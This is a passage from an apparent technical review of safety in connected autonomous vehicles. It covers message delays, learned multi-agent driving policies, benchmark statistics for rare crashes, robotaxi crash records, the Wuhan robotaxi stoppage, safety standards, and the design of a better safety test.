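The car can still give messages too much weight. In one of the paper's examples, a weight of 0.03 on the distant car's speed is safe and a weight of 0.5 is unsafe. If the distant car is 5 m/s faster, its message adds 0.15 m/s² to the requested acceleration with the lower weight and 2.5 m/s² with the higher one. The larger increase could push the car towards a vehicle just ahead that hasn't sped up yet. Chen, Orosz and Molnar add a barrier-function shield that intervenes when necessary, so the car can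 use a more responsive setting.

Chen, Orosz and Molnar find that without the shield, no choice of weights makes this controller safe once the response lag exceeds a critical value. Their analysis leaves out braking limits, so a real car could become unsafe at a shorter lag.

A high limit on message age lets a car act on outdated information, while a low one makes it switch repeatedly between using messages and its fallback. Suppose a car is sent ten messages a second with a latency of 31 ms and loses 38% of them, the loss rate measured for the CooperScene dataset. A limit of 250 ms would trigger the fallback nearly once a second even if the losses were independent. Each time, the car would need a larger gap, and if it braked to open one, the cars behind would have to brake too. Requiring several good messages before closing the gap again would reduce the switching, but the car would spend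 more time at the larger gap.

Smith and colleagues' small cars took 7 to 14% longer to finish with messages switched off. This is the closest measurement of how much a fallback slows driving, but it approximates a permanent fallback and leaves out the moment of switching, when a car that has been following closely suddenly needs more room.

### Penalising disagreement between models

A shield can block a dangerous action, but it doesn't help the policy learn a better one. For policies trained on narrow records, one safeguard is to discourage actions whose results are hard to predict. The on-ramp study did this by penalizing disagreement among its seven prediction networks. Liu, Xie and Xiong made each network skip a random part of every batch of training data, so that the predictions would differ where records are scarce.

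The penalty subtracts half of the disagreement from the predicted reward. A familiar joint action with a predicted reward of 8 and a disagreement of 1 scores 7.5, while an unfamiliar one with a predicted reward of 9 and a disagreement of 6 scores 6, so the policy learns to prefer the familiar action. The study's stopping rule ends an imagined drive when the disagreement reaches a level that only 5% of the validation examples exceed.

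Liu, Xie and Xiong didn't test the method without the penalty or the stopping rule, so how much either contributed to the shorter travel times is unknown. The study also has no collision counts, so it provides no evidence that penalising disagreement makes driving safer.

The method can also fail without warning. If no recorded driver braked hard, all seven networks may predict that cars hold their speed, and their predictions will agree because the same data is missing for all of them. The method should add little computation on the road, since the seven networks are needed only during training. Like other forms of pessimism, though, the penalty can make the policy avoid a good but rare manoeuvre.

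### Planning for the worst plausible model

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Uncertainty-Aware Pessimistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that direct estimates of uncertainty can be unreliable, especially when they come from neural networks. Their method considers a set of traffic models $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{D}}$ that all stay close to the model that best fits the data. It looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them:

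$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{D}}}V(\pi,M),$$

where $V(\pi,M)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ if model $M$ is correct.

Suppose the data fit two models of an approaching driver, one who yields and one who doesn't. Going earns 10 if the driver yields and −100 otherwise, while waiting earns 5 either way. A policy that compares worst cases waits, because going could earn −100. If nearly every driver would have yielded, the car loses time at almost every encounter. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may sacrifice some performance for safety.

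Wen and colleagues tested the method with eight CAVs and 4 to 12 human-driven vehicles on a simulated figure-eight road with an unsignalled junction. The cars travelled farther than with most other learning methods, but not as far as with a rule-based controller. They do not report collision counts. Crashes probably shorten the distance travelled, but so does unnecessary waiting, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

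The cars gathered new experience in each of 20 training episodes, so the experiment also isn't a clean test of learning from a fixed dataset. Wen and colleagues leave out-of-distribution data, the main danger of training on a narrow dataset, to future work.

The cars exchanged only training examples, at the end of each episode. Late delivery would slow learning but would not give a car wrong information about where its neighbours are. Extending the range from 100 to 200 metres increased communication fivefold and improved driving very little.

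### Rare events and self-play

An engineer can add rare events to a simulator by hand, such as the emergency stops and forced lane changes that made collisions much more common at the junction without traffic lights. But these scenarios include only the dangers that someone thought of.

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that automates the search for difficult situations. In self-play, copies of the same policy train by driving among one another. Half of the cars also earn a reward for making their three nearest neighbours less certain. The method measures uncertainty by running a car's network five times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. Only an increase in uncertainty earns the reward, so a car gains nothing by staying beside a neighbour that is already uncertain.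 As the other cars learn to deal with one kind of difficult situation, the rewarded cars have to find new ones. After training, every car drives normally.

| Test data | Score, ordinary self-play | Score, uncertainty-driven | Collisions, ordinary self-play | Collisions, uncertainty-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
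| Argoverse 2 | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

The improvement is mostly in vehicles reaching their destinations. On the Waymo data, collisions rose by about 17%. On nuPlan and Argoverse 2, collision rates changed by less than they varied between training runs. The other vehicles in those two tests replayed recordings and couldn't react, which raises collision rates for every method.

The collision rate is a better guide to safety than the score. Marvi and colleagues define the score as the share of runs that reach the goal without a collision, but their policy scored 99.12% while colliding in 9.53% of runs. Under that definition it could have scored at most 90.47%, so the score and the collision rate must count different things.

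Marvi and colleagues argue that a car can have a low collision rate merely because it avoids difficult manoeuvres, and that the extra Waymo collisions came from failed attempts to make progress. That is a good reason to measure progress too, but a crash during such an attempt is still a safety problem. The reward also didn't include traffic rules. The cars exchanged no V2X messages, so the results don't show whether the method helps when messages are delayed.

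The uncertainty measure itself may be more useful for safety. In the most uncertain tenth of cases, 14.96% of cars collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth. A car could slow down or hand over to a simpler controller when its uncertainty is high. But about 85% of the cars in the most uncertain tenth had no such failure, so slowing all of them would cause many unnecessary delays. Marvi and colleagues also don't report how long before a failure the uncertainty rises, so it's unclear whether a car would have time to react.

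### Should a car depend on messages at all?

Many vehicles won't send messages. *Connected Cruise and Traffic Control for Pairs of Connected Automated Vehicles* (2022) points out that connectivity is voluntary, so owners of human-driven cars may not buy a radio. A car that receives no messages could be on an empty road or about to meet an unconnected vehicle. It needs to avoid that vehicle with its own sensors, so messages seem unnecessary.

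Some evidence suggests that messages still help. In Smith and colleagues' simulation, they cut the share of actions the shield corrected from 18.7% to 11.4%. At ten actions a second, that is a change from about one correction every 0.5 seconds to one every 0.9 seconds. Fewer corrections should make driving smoother and leave fewer moments when safety depends entirely on the shield.

The intervention rate counts the shield's corrections, not collisions. The shield also uses messages, so switching them off changes the information available to both the shield and the policy. Smith and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the policy to drive without messages. If they didn't, some of the difference could come from removing information the policy was trained to use. A 39% drop is still large enough to be a good reason to use messages when they are available.

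A sensible rule is to let messages make a car more cautious but never to treat a missing message as proof that the road is clear. Suppose a parked van leaves only 10 metres of road visible. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² can go at most 40 km/h if it has to stop within that distance. Under this rule, the car slows further if a message reports a hidden cyclist, and it stays within 40 km/h if no message arrives.

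This rule gives up much of the traffic flow that cooperation could provide, especially in platoons. Suppose cars at 90 km/h need a one-second gap with sensors alone and a 0.6-second gap with fresh messages. Always keeping the longer gap adds 10 metres between cars. If each car is 4.5 metres long, the lane then carries about a third fewer cars.

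## Why can good benchmark scores understate the risk on real roads?

A learned driving policy can score well on a benchmark and still be dangerous, because most benchmarks use delays, scenes and partners much like those in training, and run too few episodes to reveal rare crashes. A policy with no collisions in 50 episodes could have a true collision rate of nearly 6%. Benchmarks can also overstate the risk, since cars in some simulators crash far more often than cars on real roads.

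### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy has a collision in a share $p$ of episodes. If the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ clean ones in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The highway policy that Smith and colleagues trained with varying delays had no collisions in 50 episodes, so at 95% confidence its true collision rate could be as high as 5.8%, or about one episode in 17. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence takes about 3,000 episodes with no collisions, or about 4,700 with one.

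*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) reports no collisions for its junction policy, MAPS, compared with 35 and 31 for two older methods. The older methods' success rates of 65% and 69% imply 100 test episodes each. This is strong evidence that MAPS is safer than the other two in this simulator, but its collision rate could still be as high as 3%. During training, MAPS had 21 collisions in 900 episodes, or 2.3%. At that rate, it would have about a 9% chance of finishing 100 episodes without a collision.

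The test at the junction without traffic lights was larger, but SIGN-MAPPO's collision rate of 0.10% there still represents only about 4 vehicles out of 4,050. If these were two crashes of two cars each, the 95% range for the rate is roughly 0.01% to 0.36%. Fan and colleagues also tested an older mixed-traffic controller, which had no collisions but got only 92.56% of vehicles through and took 53 seconds on average. Having no collisions doesn't establish that the older controller is safer, because a controller that averages three crashes per 45 runs would still have a 5% chance of none.

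All these limits assume that the test episodes are independent samples of the traffic the car will meet. Running one scene 3,000 times with small variations tests that scene thoroughly but provides very little evidence about how the car will handle a different junction.

### Delays like those in training

Testing a policy with the same two-step delay it was trained on shows only that it can handle that delay. Many tests show even less. Li and colleagues, for example, added delay when they compared planned paths but not when they let the car drive.

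Fan and colleagues tested a range of delays, but their simulator updates communication only once per 0.1-second decision step. It represents a 30 ms delay as an average, by delivering some records a full step late and the rest on time. The simulated cars also all decide at the same moments, whereas real cars would decide at slightly different moments, using messages that arrived in between.

An average loss rate can hide long gaps in communication. Suppose a car should receive ten messages a second and loses 10% of them. If the losses are random, the chance that any given ten consecutive messages are all lost is one in ten billion. But if a line of parked vans blocks the link for one full second in every ten, the loss rate is the same and the car regularly misses ten messages in a row. At 50 km/h, it travels 14 metres during each gap. A benchmark result for "10% packet loss" could describe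 either link, but most simulations use random losses.

### Test scenes like the training scenes

Benchmarks for learned driving often split one set of recordings at random into training and test scenes. This prevents a policy from scoring well by memorising the test scenes, but it doesn't measure how the policy performs in situations missing from the recordings.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how similar training and test sets can be. They split 4,000 nine-second scenes from Singapore into 3,200 for training and 800 for testing, then tried to tell the two sets apart with a classifier that used nine features, such as vehicle speeds and spacing. The classifier scored 0.501, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

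In the same experiment, a policy trained to imitate drivers in Singapore reached its goal in 55% of the Singapore test scenes, while a policy trained the same way on drivers in Boston reached it in 42% of those scenes. A developer who trained and tested within one city would not have seen that drop.

Wang and colleagues' method, NOMAD, starts with the Boston policy and trains it further in a simulator built from Singapore's road map, where copies of the policy drive among one another. Without recordings of Singapore's drivers, it raised the success rate to as much as 94%, mostly because the policy stayed on the road and arrived on time more often. In one comparison, failures fell from 57.7% to 7.7% of runs, but failures involving a collision fell only 3.2 percentage points, from 3.9% to 0.7%. Someone who saw only the 50-point improvement could easily overestimate how many crashes the method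 prevented.

The test scenes don't require much coordination. The median scene has three vehicles, and the median share of vehicles moving at the start is only half. If two cars have to coordinate in only 2% of scenes, a policy that fails half of those and none of the others will score 99%. nuScenes has the same problem, since all the planned collisions came from about 2.4% of the test.

Changing the traffic can greatly change the collision rate even when the learning method stays the same. In *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fan (2025) simulated a network of 14 junctions, some with fixed traffic lights and some where "robot vehicles" decided when to go. Between 0.12% and 3.39% of vehicles collided, depending on the arrangement, while the rate in a baseline network reached 6.89%.

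With 60% robot vehicles, cutting traffic by a quarter reduced the collision rate from 0.88% to 0.12% on a network with lights at two junctions, but raised it from 0.79% to 0.95% on a network with lights at four. Testing only the first network would have missed that lighter traffic can make this policy less safe.

### Partners trained together

Policies that train together can learn a convention that other policies don't share. Suppose one company's cars always give way to a car on their right, and another company's to a car on their left. Each fleet scores perfectly when tested with its own cars.

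Suppose a car from the first company approaches a crossing from the south and one from the second approaches from the west. Both go, the first because the other car is on its left and the second because the other car is on its right. If the cars swap positions, both wait. Neither company could have found these problems by testing only its own cars.

Cross-play addresses this problem by testing a policy with partners that were trained separately. Wang and colleagues trained NOMAD five times from different random starting points and tested all 25 pairings at 48 stages of training across three pairs of cities. The average success rate with an unfamiliar partner always stayed within half a percentage point of the rate with a copy of the same policy.

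This is good evidence that NOMAD's five versions didn't develop incompatible conventions, but weaker evidence that they could drive with another company's cars. All five started from the same imitation policy, and training penalised them for moving too far from it, which Wang and colleagues think is why they remained compatible. They also had the same reward and map. Collisions accounted for so few of the failures that a change in the number of collisions would barely have affected the success rate, and with three vehicles in a typical scene, there were few chances for conventions to clash.

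A stricter test would pair the policy with vehicles controlled by policies that other teams trained, using different algorithms and different recordings. It would also include cars with no radio, since the policy may have learned to rely on replies from every vehicle it encounters.

### Recorded traffic that can't react

In a log-replay test, the policy controls one car while every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements. Wang and colleagues found that NOMAD succeeded less often there than when it controlled all the cars. They suggest that some of its merges and decisions to yield relied on other cars responding. NOMAD still did much better than the policy that hadn't adapted to the new city.

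Log replay makes some situations too hard. If the policy stops where the recorded driver kept going, the replayed car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have braked. The collision then counts against the policy even if it was right to stop.

Replaying recorded drivers makes other situations too easy. Suppose a recorded driver, B, slowed down to let another driver, A, cross. When a policy takes over A's car, B still slows down at the same moment and leaves a gap, even if the message stating A's intention would have reached B half a second late, or if A hesitates in a way that would have made a real driver go first. B also isn't running a learned policy on delayed data, so the replay can't include the case in which both cars choose Go because each estimates that the other is farther back than it is.

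Log replay is therefore useful for checking whether a policy depends too heavily on cooperative partners, but it is a poor test of V2V coordination, where the main danger is that two cars react to each other's outdated information.

### Scores that leave out crashes

According to Fan, research on multi-agent traffic control has focused on travel times and queues and largely neglected safety. For example, the results of the on-ramp experiment with offline data include a large saving in travel time but no collision rate.

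Average travel time can improve when vehicles fail, because those that never get through are left out of the average. In SIGN-MAPPO's tests, sending every CAV straight into the junction gave an average crossing time of 30.4 seconds, compared with 35.3 seconds for the trained policy, but it also left 30% of vehicles stuck or crashed.

A collision count alone can also be misleading. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *VehicleArena*, where language models drove cars and served passengers in a simulated city. Each model had 112 tasks, and in 32 of them it shared the road with three other cars, each with its own language model and destination. The time limit was usually ten seconds more than SUMO's built-in driver needed for the same scene.

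| Model | Collisions in all tasks | Average speed | Arrived on time in shared-road tasks | Driving-quality score in shared-road tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 11.4 km/h | 9.4% | 87.2 |
| MIMO-V2.6-Pro | 0 | 16.8 km/h | 62.5% | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 | 19.2 km/h | 65.6% | 82.4 |

GPT-5.6-Sol had no collisions and the best driving-quality score on shared roads, but it reached its destination on time in only 3 of 32 tasks. MIMO-V2.6-Pro also had no collisions and arrived on time in 20. The two models would tie if ranked only by collisions, and GPT-5.6-Sol would come first if ranked only by driving quality. No model arrived in more than about 66% of tasks in either group.

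Yang and colleagues also measured the effect on surrounding vehicles by rerunning each scene with SUMO's built-in driver in the tested car and an otherwise identical setup. Compared with that driver, every language model lowered the share of surrounding vehicles that reached their destinations, mostly by delaying them. Some models also increased collisions among these vehicles.

Driving benchmarks often don't count crashes and delays among the other vehicles on the road. A car that stops in the middle of a junction may have a perfect record while two other cars crash trying to avoid it. The language models in VehicleArena drive very differently from the small networks used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, so their arrival rates are weak evidence about policies trained for V2V coordination. But any cooperative-driving test could count crashes and delays for all vehicles in the same way.

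### One stress at a time

Most robustness tests change one condition and hold the rest constant. Five problems, such as delay, packet loss, heavy traffic, aggressive drivers and rain, can occur in 32 combinations, including the case where none is present. Testing each problem separately, along with a normal run, covers six of the 32.

SIGN-MAPPO performed well with heavy traffic and with aggressive drivers separately, but not when the two were combined and sudden manoeuvres were added. Fan and colleagues didn't test sudden manoeuvres alone, so the manoeuvres may account for most of the extra collisions. Either way, the separate results weren't enough to predict the combined one.

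*VehicleArena* gives a clearer example of two demands interfering with each other. When Yang and colleagues switched off the passenger's requests, one model's arrival rate rose from 48% to 60% and another's from 50% to 63%, partly because passengers sometimes asked the car to drive slowly and it then missed the deadline. Neither a driving test without passengers nor a test of passenger requests in a parked car would have revealed this.

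### When simulations overstate the risk

Some simulated collision rates are too high to be credible forecasts. In Fan's baseline network with 20% robot vehicles, 6.89% of 7,897 vehicles collided. That is about 544 vehicles at 14 junctions in 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). Simulated humans drove most of the vehicles in the network, and real human drivers don't crash that often in any city.

SIGN-MAPPO's much lower rate of 0.10%, or 1,000 collisions per million crossings, is still high by the standards of real roads. Human drivers in four US cities had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, according to Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) figures reported by Smart Cities Dive. If a city driver crosses five junctions per mile, that is less than one crash per million crossings, even if every crash happens at a junction, so SIGN-MAPPO's rate is more than 1,000 times the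 human rate. Simulators also count minor bumps that nobody would report, but allowing for those would probably reduce the gap by a factor of five or ten, leaving SIGN-MAPPO's rate more than 100 times as high.

Part of the gap comes from the setting, which is deliberately difficult. A city would normally put traffic lights at such a busy junction. Real drivers also brake, swerve and make eye contact in ways that simulated drivers don't.

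The simulated CAVs also rely entirely on radio, whereas a real car could stay out of the junction when its own sensors contradict a message. If those sensors detected nine out of ten conflicts in time, and the car always acted on these detections, a simulation without sensors would show ten times as many collisions from late messages as would occur on the road.

The remaining tenth would include the conflicts where V2V is most useful, such as a car approaching from behind a building. Simulations without sensors or fallbacks are therefore better for comparing policies than for estimating how many crashes would happen on a real road.

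### What robotaxi crash records add

The best evidence that automated cars can be safe on real roads comes from robotaxis. By the end of June 2026, the US company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable streets (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77), and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

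On its safety page, Waymo classifies many crashes as "V2V", meaning only that one vehicle hit another. It counted 15 V2V crashes with an injury at junctions, compared with the 404 expected from its benchmark for human drivers. This is a remarkable result, but the cars find their own way through junctions, so it has nothing to do with radio messages between vehicles.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside analysis, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

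The benefit varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. *Rise of the machines*, the source of these figures, limits its conclusions to the driverless vehicles it examined. That limit is sensible even for other robotaxis, and a policy that negotiates by radio differs much more from the vehicles studied.

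Because robotaxis drive without messages from other cars, the 271 million miles appear to provide no evidence on whether two cars can agree on who goes first when their messages arrive late. The records do support the argument that good sensors and a cautious fallback can prevent most crashes without any messages. This is a reason to expect a real CAV to do better than a simulated one that relies on radio alone.

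Robotaxis also show that a long safety record doesn't mean the data cover every situation. By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars kept encountering situations they had no script for. New cities bring new situations, and a safety rate averaged over familiar streets is weak evidence of how the cars will handle them.

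### When a whole fleet stops

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Some were stranded in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Local police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", and Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation.

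Caixin Global (2026) describes a suspected failure that triggered safety stops in Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan, followed by minor collisions but no injuries. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in one car cited a "network issue", according to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was the more likely cause.

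If that is right, the cars probably lost something the whole fleet shared, such as a network connection or a central server. Wuhan is an example of how a fleet can become dangerous when a connection fails, even if each car does what its designers intended. It isn't a documented V2V failure, because none of these reports describes cars acting on late messages from one another.

It also shows two weaknesses in ordinary safety tests. First, a simulation would usually record a stopped car as safe, or at worst as a timeout, but on an elevated road it is an obstacle. Second, collision statistics treat each car or episode as independent. Wuhan had more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars, so a fault that stops 100 of them affects up to a tenth of the fleet at once. Driving millions of miles without such a fault provides little evidence of how much damage the first one will do.

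A fleet that coordinates by V2V could have the same kind of failure if interference blocked the radio channel across a district, or if a software update gave every car the wrong time. All the cars would then switch to their fallback at the same time. In a platoon, each car would try to open a larger gap while the cars behind it did the same.

### What the rules require

Existing safety standards recognise both late messages and narrow data, but mostly let the manufacturer decide how much of either is acceptable. ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in vehicle electronics, lists communication faults for designers to consider, including lost information, delayed information, and information that reaches only some of its intended receivers. This last fault could make two cars at a crossing rank themselves differently.

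A message can also be dangerously old when nothing has failed, for example because the sender transmits only twice a second. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, in which a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Developers who follow it must look for unidentified hazardous situations and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For machine-learned components, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on whether the training and test data represent the conditions of use.

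These standards describe a process and the evidence it should produce, but they don't set a maximum message age for two cars sharing a junction or a minimum number of near misses in the training data. A manufacturer could follow the process carefully and still choose a test with random packet loss and familiar partners.

US crash-reporting rules give limited help in checking the result. A federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but, as IIHS points out, not the miles they drive. Only Waymo provides its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and read the crash descriptions to decide which incidents were comparable with human crashes. *Rise of the machines* calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. To investigate a V2V crash, researchers would also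 need to know what data each car had received and how old the data was.

Gioino reports that Beijing imposed a suspension a few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage. A suspension can limit exposure to a problem, but it doesn't establish what a car must do when its connection fails.

### A test that would reveal the risk

The most useful experiment would vary message delay and data coverage together. Researchers would train policies on a broad set of records and on a narrow one, then test both with fresh and late messages. The two sets should be the same size, and the narrow one should leave out whole kinds of event, such as hard braking. Otherwise the experiment would measure the amount of data instead of its coverage. Suppose the collision rates were:

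| | Fresh messages | Late messages |
|---|---|---|
| Broad records | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Narrow records | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Delay adds 0.2 percentage points with broad records and 1.6 with narrow ones. The difference between these is the interaction:

$$I=(2.0-0.4)-(0.3-0.1)=1.4\ \text{percentage points}.$$

If the effects of the two problems added up, the last rate would be 0.6%. If each problem multiplied the rate independently, it would be 1.2%. At 2.0%, the problems would be making each other worse by either measure. With 3,000 episodes for each of the four combinations, the standard error of $I$ would be about 0.3 points, so an effect of this size would be easy to detect. The total of 12,000 episodes is only slightly more than the 10,000 that Yu and colleagues report for their simulated junction. Each combination would also need several separate training runs, because a single policy can be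 unusually good or bad by chance.

The simulator should take its message delays and losses from recordings of real radio links, such as those made for CooperScene. It should replay them in their original order, so that a building that blocked ten messages in a row on the road also blocks ten in a row in the test. It should also replay links recorded at the same time together, because cars that compete for one channel tend to lose messages at the same time. Recordings from one set of streets could be used for training and those from another for testing.

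The test scenes need similar separation. Researchers could keep every emergency stop, every merge or every scene from one city out of the training data, rather than dividing the records at random. They should then report the collision rate for each kind of situation, since an overall average would hide the failures of a policy that drives badly only on slip roads. The other vehicles should react to the ones being tested and include human-driven cars, CAVs without a working radio, and CAVs running other research teams' policies.

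Random sampling is a slow way to find rare crashes. Showing that a policy's crash rate is no higher than the human rate estimated above, about 0.8 per million crossings, would take some 3.7 million clean crossings. Researchers can instead make dangerous events common in the test and correct for this afterwards:

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how often that kind of episode happens on real roads, and $q(x_i)$ is how often it happens in the test.

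Suppose a driver ahead brakes suddenly in one encounter out of 1,000, and the policy crashes in 10% of those cases and in no others. Its true rate is one crash per 10,000 encounters, so collecting 100 crashes by random sampling would take about a million encounters. If half of the test encounters include sudden braking, collecting 100 crashes takes only about 2,000. Weighting each crash by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 corrects for the extra braking, so the estimated rate is still one in 10,000.

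Calculating the crash rate this way requires a good estimate of how often the event happens. If sudden braking occurs once in 200 encounters instead of the assumed once in 1,000, the calculated rate will be five times too low. The calculation also covers only events that someone included, so researchers would need an automated search for new ones, such as the self-play method that rewards cars for making their neighbours uncertain.

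The last stage tests the policy on hardware, first in scaled-down cars and then in full-size cars on a closed track. No team could drive enough track encounters to measure a rate of one crash in 10,000, but the track tests can check the simulator. The cars would record the age of every message when the policy used it, the error in each predicted position, and how long the brakes took to respond. If messages in the simulator were at most 300 ms old and the track produces gaps of a second, the researchers should correct the simulator and rerun the whole test before anyone relies on its collision rate.
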